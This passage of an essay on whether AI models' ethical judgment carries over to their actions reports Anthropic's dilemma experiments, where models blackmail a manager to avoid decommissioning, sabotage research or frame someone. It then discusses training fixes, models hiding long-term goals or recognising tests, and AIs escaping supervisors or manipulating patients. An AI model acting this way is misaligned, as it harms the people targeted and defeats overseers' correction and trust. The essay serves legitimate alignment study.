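Newer reasoning models showed a similar gap in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases. They usually calculated the tax despite contradictions, even though they could flag these contradictions when asked to check.

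*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values language models stated with the actions they favored in a range of cultural and social scenarios. For models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.653. The researchers called the gaps alarming but said firm conclusions would need further validation.

A mismatch of this kind does not show whether the statement or the action is at fault. A model's stated values might favor independence while its chosen action is to ask one's parents for permission, and the action may be closer to its usual behavior. The result shows that a model's stated values predict its actions poorly. To learn whether judgment can guide conduct, researchers have to change one and measure the effect on the other.

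### Training a model to give advice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run experiments of this kind. They grew out of a set of fictional dilemmas in which an unethical act would help a model reach its goal. In one, the model learns from emails that its new managers are about to decommission it, and that one of them, Kyle, is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail.

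Before blackmailing Kyle, one model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and called the matter an ethical gray area. It went ahead because being decommissioned would end its ability to pursue its goal. The model noticed the ethical problem, but its goal seems to have weakened its judgment of how serious the problem was, so this is not a pure case of knowing without doing.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to prevent misbehavior, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the model's rate of misbehavior over three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

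| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first kind of training demonstrated the desired behavior about 10,000 times but had little effect. In the last kind, the user always faced the dilemma, never the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. Practice in judging other people's choices therefore changed what the model did when it had to choose for itself.

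To make each example of advice, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So Sonnet 4 judged better with a written standard than without one, and training on those better judgments improved its own conduct. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, although people had to supply the standard.

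The experiment also suggests that the content of the training conversations mattered more than their format, which complicates the explanation of why the problem arose. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the problem largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without tasks in which the model used tools to act. Good behavior learned in conversation had not carried over well to action. But the advice examples were ordinary chat too, and the behavior learned from them did carry over.

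Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered misbehavior on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best overall on an older version of the audit.

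Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, since more training text could have improved both recall and behavior.

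Some signs suggest that the models had not fully adopted the values. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It may have treated the scenario as a story about another AI and behaved as AIs in stories often do.

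One objection to *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, an essay that welcomes this kind of training, is that a model may have learned something that merely correlated with ethical behavior in training. It might also have become better at recognizing tests. The improvement on audits is evidence against a trick that works only on the original dilemmas, but a model that recognizes tests could also do better on audits. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that they have ruled out harmful behavior elsewhere, or that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

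It is uncertain how well these methods will work on more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Sonnet- and Haiku-class models. They applied the methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but they had no systematic evidence about the effect of scale. They also do not fully understand why some of the methods work, which makes their effects in new settings harder to predict.

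### Does good judgment make alignment easier?

Millidge argued that values "fall out mostly for free" when a model learns about the world from human text, because people constantly discuss values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett drew a narrower conclusion from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long warned that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster.

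MIRI's researchers had illustrated the danger with stories about instructions that go wrong. In one, a person who wants to save their mother from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, so a genie throws her out. In another, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett took these stories to mean that it would be hard to specify what people want in enough detail for a machine to pursue it safely.

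Barnett argued that GPT-4 made that problem look much easier because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least in text. Developers could also ask GPT-4 about an outcome and use its answer to train another system, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy, and said that getting an AI to adopt the right goal was an unsolved problem.

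Yudkowsky replied that an advanced AI's ability to predict what people would approve of had never been in doubt. He said the difficulty was getting an AI to prefer what humans value, and that modeling those values better did little to solve it. He compared progress in modeling them to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He argued that the complexity of human values still mattered because a complicated goal is harder to instill than a simple one. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned in the post.

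Much of the exchange concerned what MIRI had said years earlier, but the more useful disagreement was over how much it helps to have a judge that people can consult. One critic pointed out that a developer could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that this solves alignment. The best reply is that a language model can assess every step an AI takes with access to the full context, while a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision. This advantage is real, but it is smaller when the judge doesn't understand the AI's plans or misses consequences that the AI foresees.

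Soares argued that GPT-4 had answered the easy questions. A model may know that someone with a flat tire and a friend in labor should call for help, but this does not mean it has identified anything that a very powerful system could safely pursue to the limit. The problem resembles reward over-optimization, in which a judge's rare errors come to dominate. Barnett agreed that a specification no better than human judgment could have strange flaws under extreme optimization, but thought that a human standard was still a reasonable starting point.

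Barnett then asked Soares to predict what people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the model to come up with the kind of indirect answer that alignment researchers have proposed on its own, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Soares considered this test only loosely related to the ability in question, so even a clear result would not settle their disagreement.

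Other participants asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. When a chatbot gives a helpful reply, predicting what people want and doing it can be the same thing. One participant answered that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the real issue is whether they would still care in new situations and under much stronger optimization. That participant would be more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, without extra filters. This question is more useful because researchers can test whether good behavior persists without first deciding what it means for a network to care.

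### What the world corrects

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and called this one of the most central technical challenges. A common explanation is that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse believes that wine glasses do not break. Its plans will fail whatever its goal, so it has a reason to correct the belief. But if it cares how many boxes it ships, not whether customers get what they ordered, its plans can work perfectly by its own standard.

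Defenders of this explanation add that abilities tend to support one another. The skills that help an AI reason about chemistry also help it with economics, but acquiring half of human values does not similarly push it to acquire the rest.

The obvious response is that developers decide what training corrects, so they can penalize a lie as consistently as a wrong sum. If a model learns never to lie, even to protect someone from a murderer, they can penalize that too, and the model can learn finer distinctions over time. On this account, values improve through feedback just as beliefs do.

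But this feedback acts only on behavior. An AI might want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and believe that pleasing its developers will give it the chance later. During training it would behave like an AI that shares their values and earn the same rewards. The optimists answer that networks acquire whatever tendencies their training reinforces, and that nobody has shown why ordinary training would produce a hidden long-term goal. Rewards alone cannot rule out such a goal, but the example doesn't establish how likely one is to arise.

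*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* says that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit their training data, which helps explain why a model that acts intelligently in training usually does so elsewhere. The essay argues that this tendency does less to make aligned behavior carry over to new situations, and that models misunderstanding what their supervisors want is not the main obstacle.

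Millidge claims that human values are relatively simple for a model that already understands the world. Another participant in the discussion of Barnett's post replied that what matters is how simple they are compared with other goals. Suppose that doing what people want and doing whatever earns their approval fit the training data equally well, but a network needs 30 extra bits of information to represent the first goal and 20 to represent the second. If each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the second is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

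A more capable network might need only 15 bits and 5 bits, which would make both goals much easier to represent but leave the odds at 1,024 to 1. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could favor human values. The example shows only that understanding those values better does not by itself make a model more likely to adopt them as its goal. Kutasov and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AIs may have worked by changing such odds, since they altered what the model expected an AI to do before any training on its conduct.

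### New options and longer tasks

In *Sharp left turn discourse* (January 2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether an AI successfully trained to have good motives would keep them as it continued to invent new options and concepts. The optimistic answer is that the AI would judge each new option by the values it already has. If an AI that wants to obey its supervisors thought of a way to escape them, it would see that escaping is disobedient and reject the idea.

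That works when a new option clearly falls under an old concept, but many new options would not. For example, a hospital's AI that tries to respect patients' wishes might discover a way of describing treatments, without saying anything false, that leads almost every patient to choose the one it recommends. Its training doesn't settle whether this respects their wishes or overrides them. Experiments can show that a physics concept invented by an AI is wrong, but no experiment can show that the hospital's AI has stretched the meaning of "respect" too far.

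Millidge's advice to treat uncertain cases as bad would help here if the AI detected the uncertainty, but an AI that had already judged its results good might miss it. People face the same problem when a new technology raises a question that their principles don't clearly answer, but they usually have years to argue about it. An AI that invented methods raising such questions every day would leave its supervisors much less time.

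Optimists can reply that a better judge also understands new concepts better. An AI clever enough to invent the persuasive description should be able to see why patients might object to it, and if it wants to respect their wishes, it should ask them. This is a good reply if the AI cares about what patients would say on reflection, but it fails if training gave the AI a cruder goal, such as getting patients to agree, that led to the same behavior as respecting their wishes in every case it encountered.

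Millidge's 2024 essay, *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, also cited the "general struggles" of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Millidge took these struggles as evidence that acting coherently over long periods is fundamentally harder than building a detailed understanding of the world through language. This account of agents' abilities is out of date as of late 2026. Agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and large teams of them work together on projects that last for weeks.

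Models gave sensible answers to ethical questions years before they could complete long tasks, which is the order Millidge's view would suggest. However, developers trained models on human text and conversation first and invested heavily in agents later, which could have produced the same order even if neither ability were harder to learn. The claim that acting is *fundamentally* harder has less support, since agents improved so much within about two years.

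The argument that models learn about values from human text does not depend on agents being weak, and neither do Millidge's points about reward model size, handling uncertainty and child development. But a gap between judgment and conduct can now cause more harm. A model that excused blackmail in 2024 could seldom have carried out a complicated plan, while agents in late 2026 often can.
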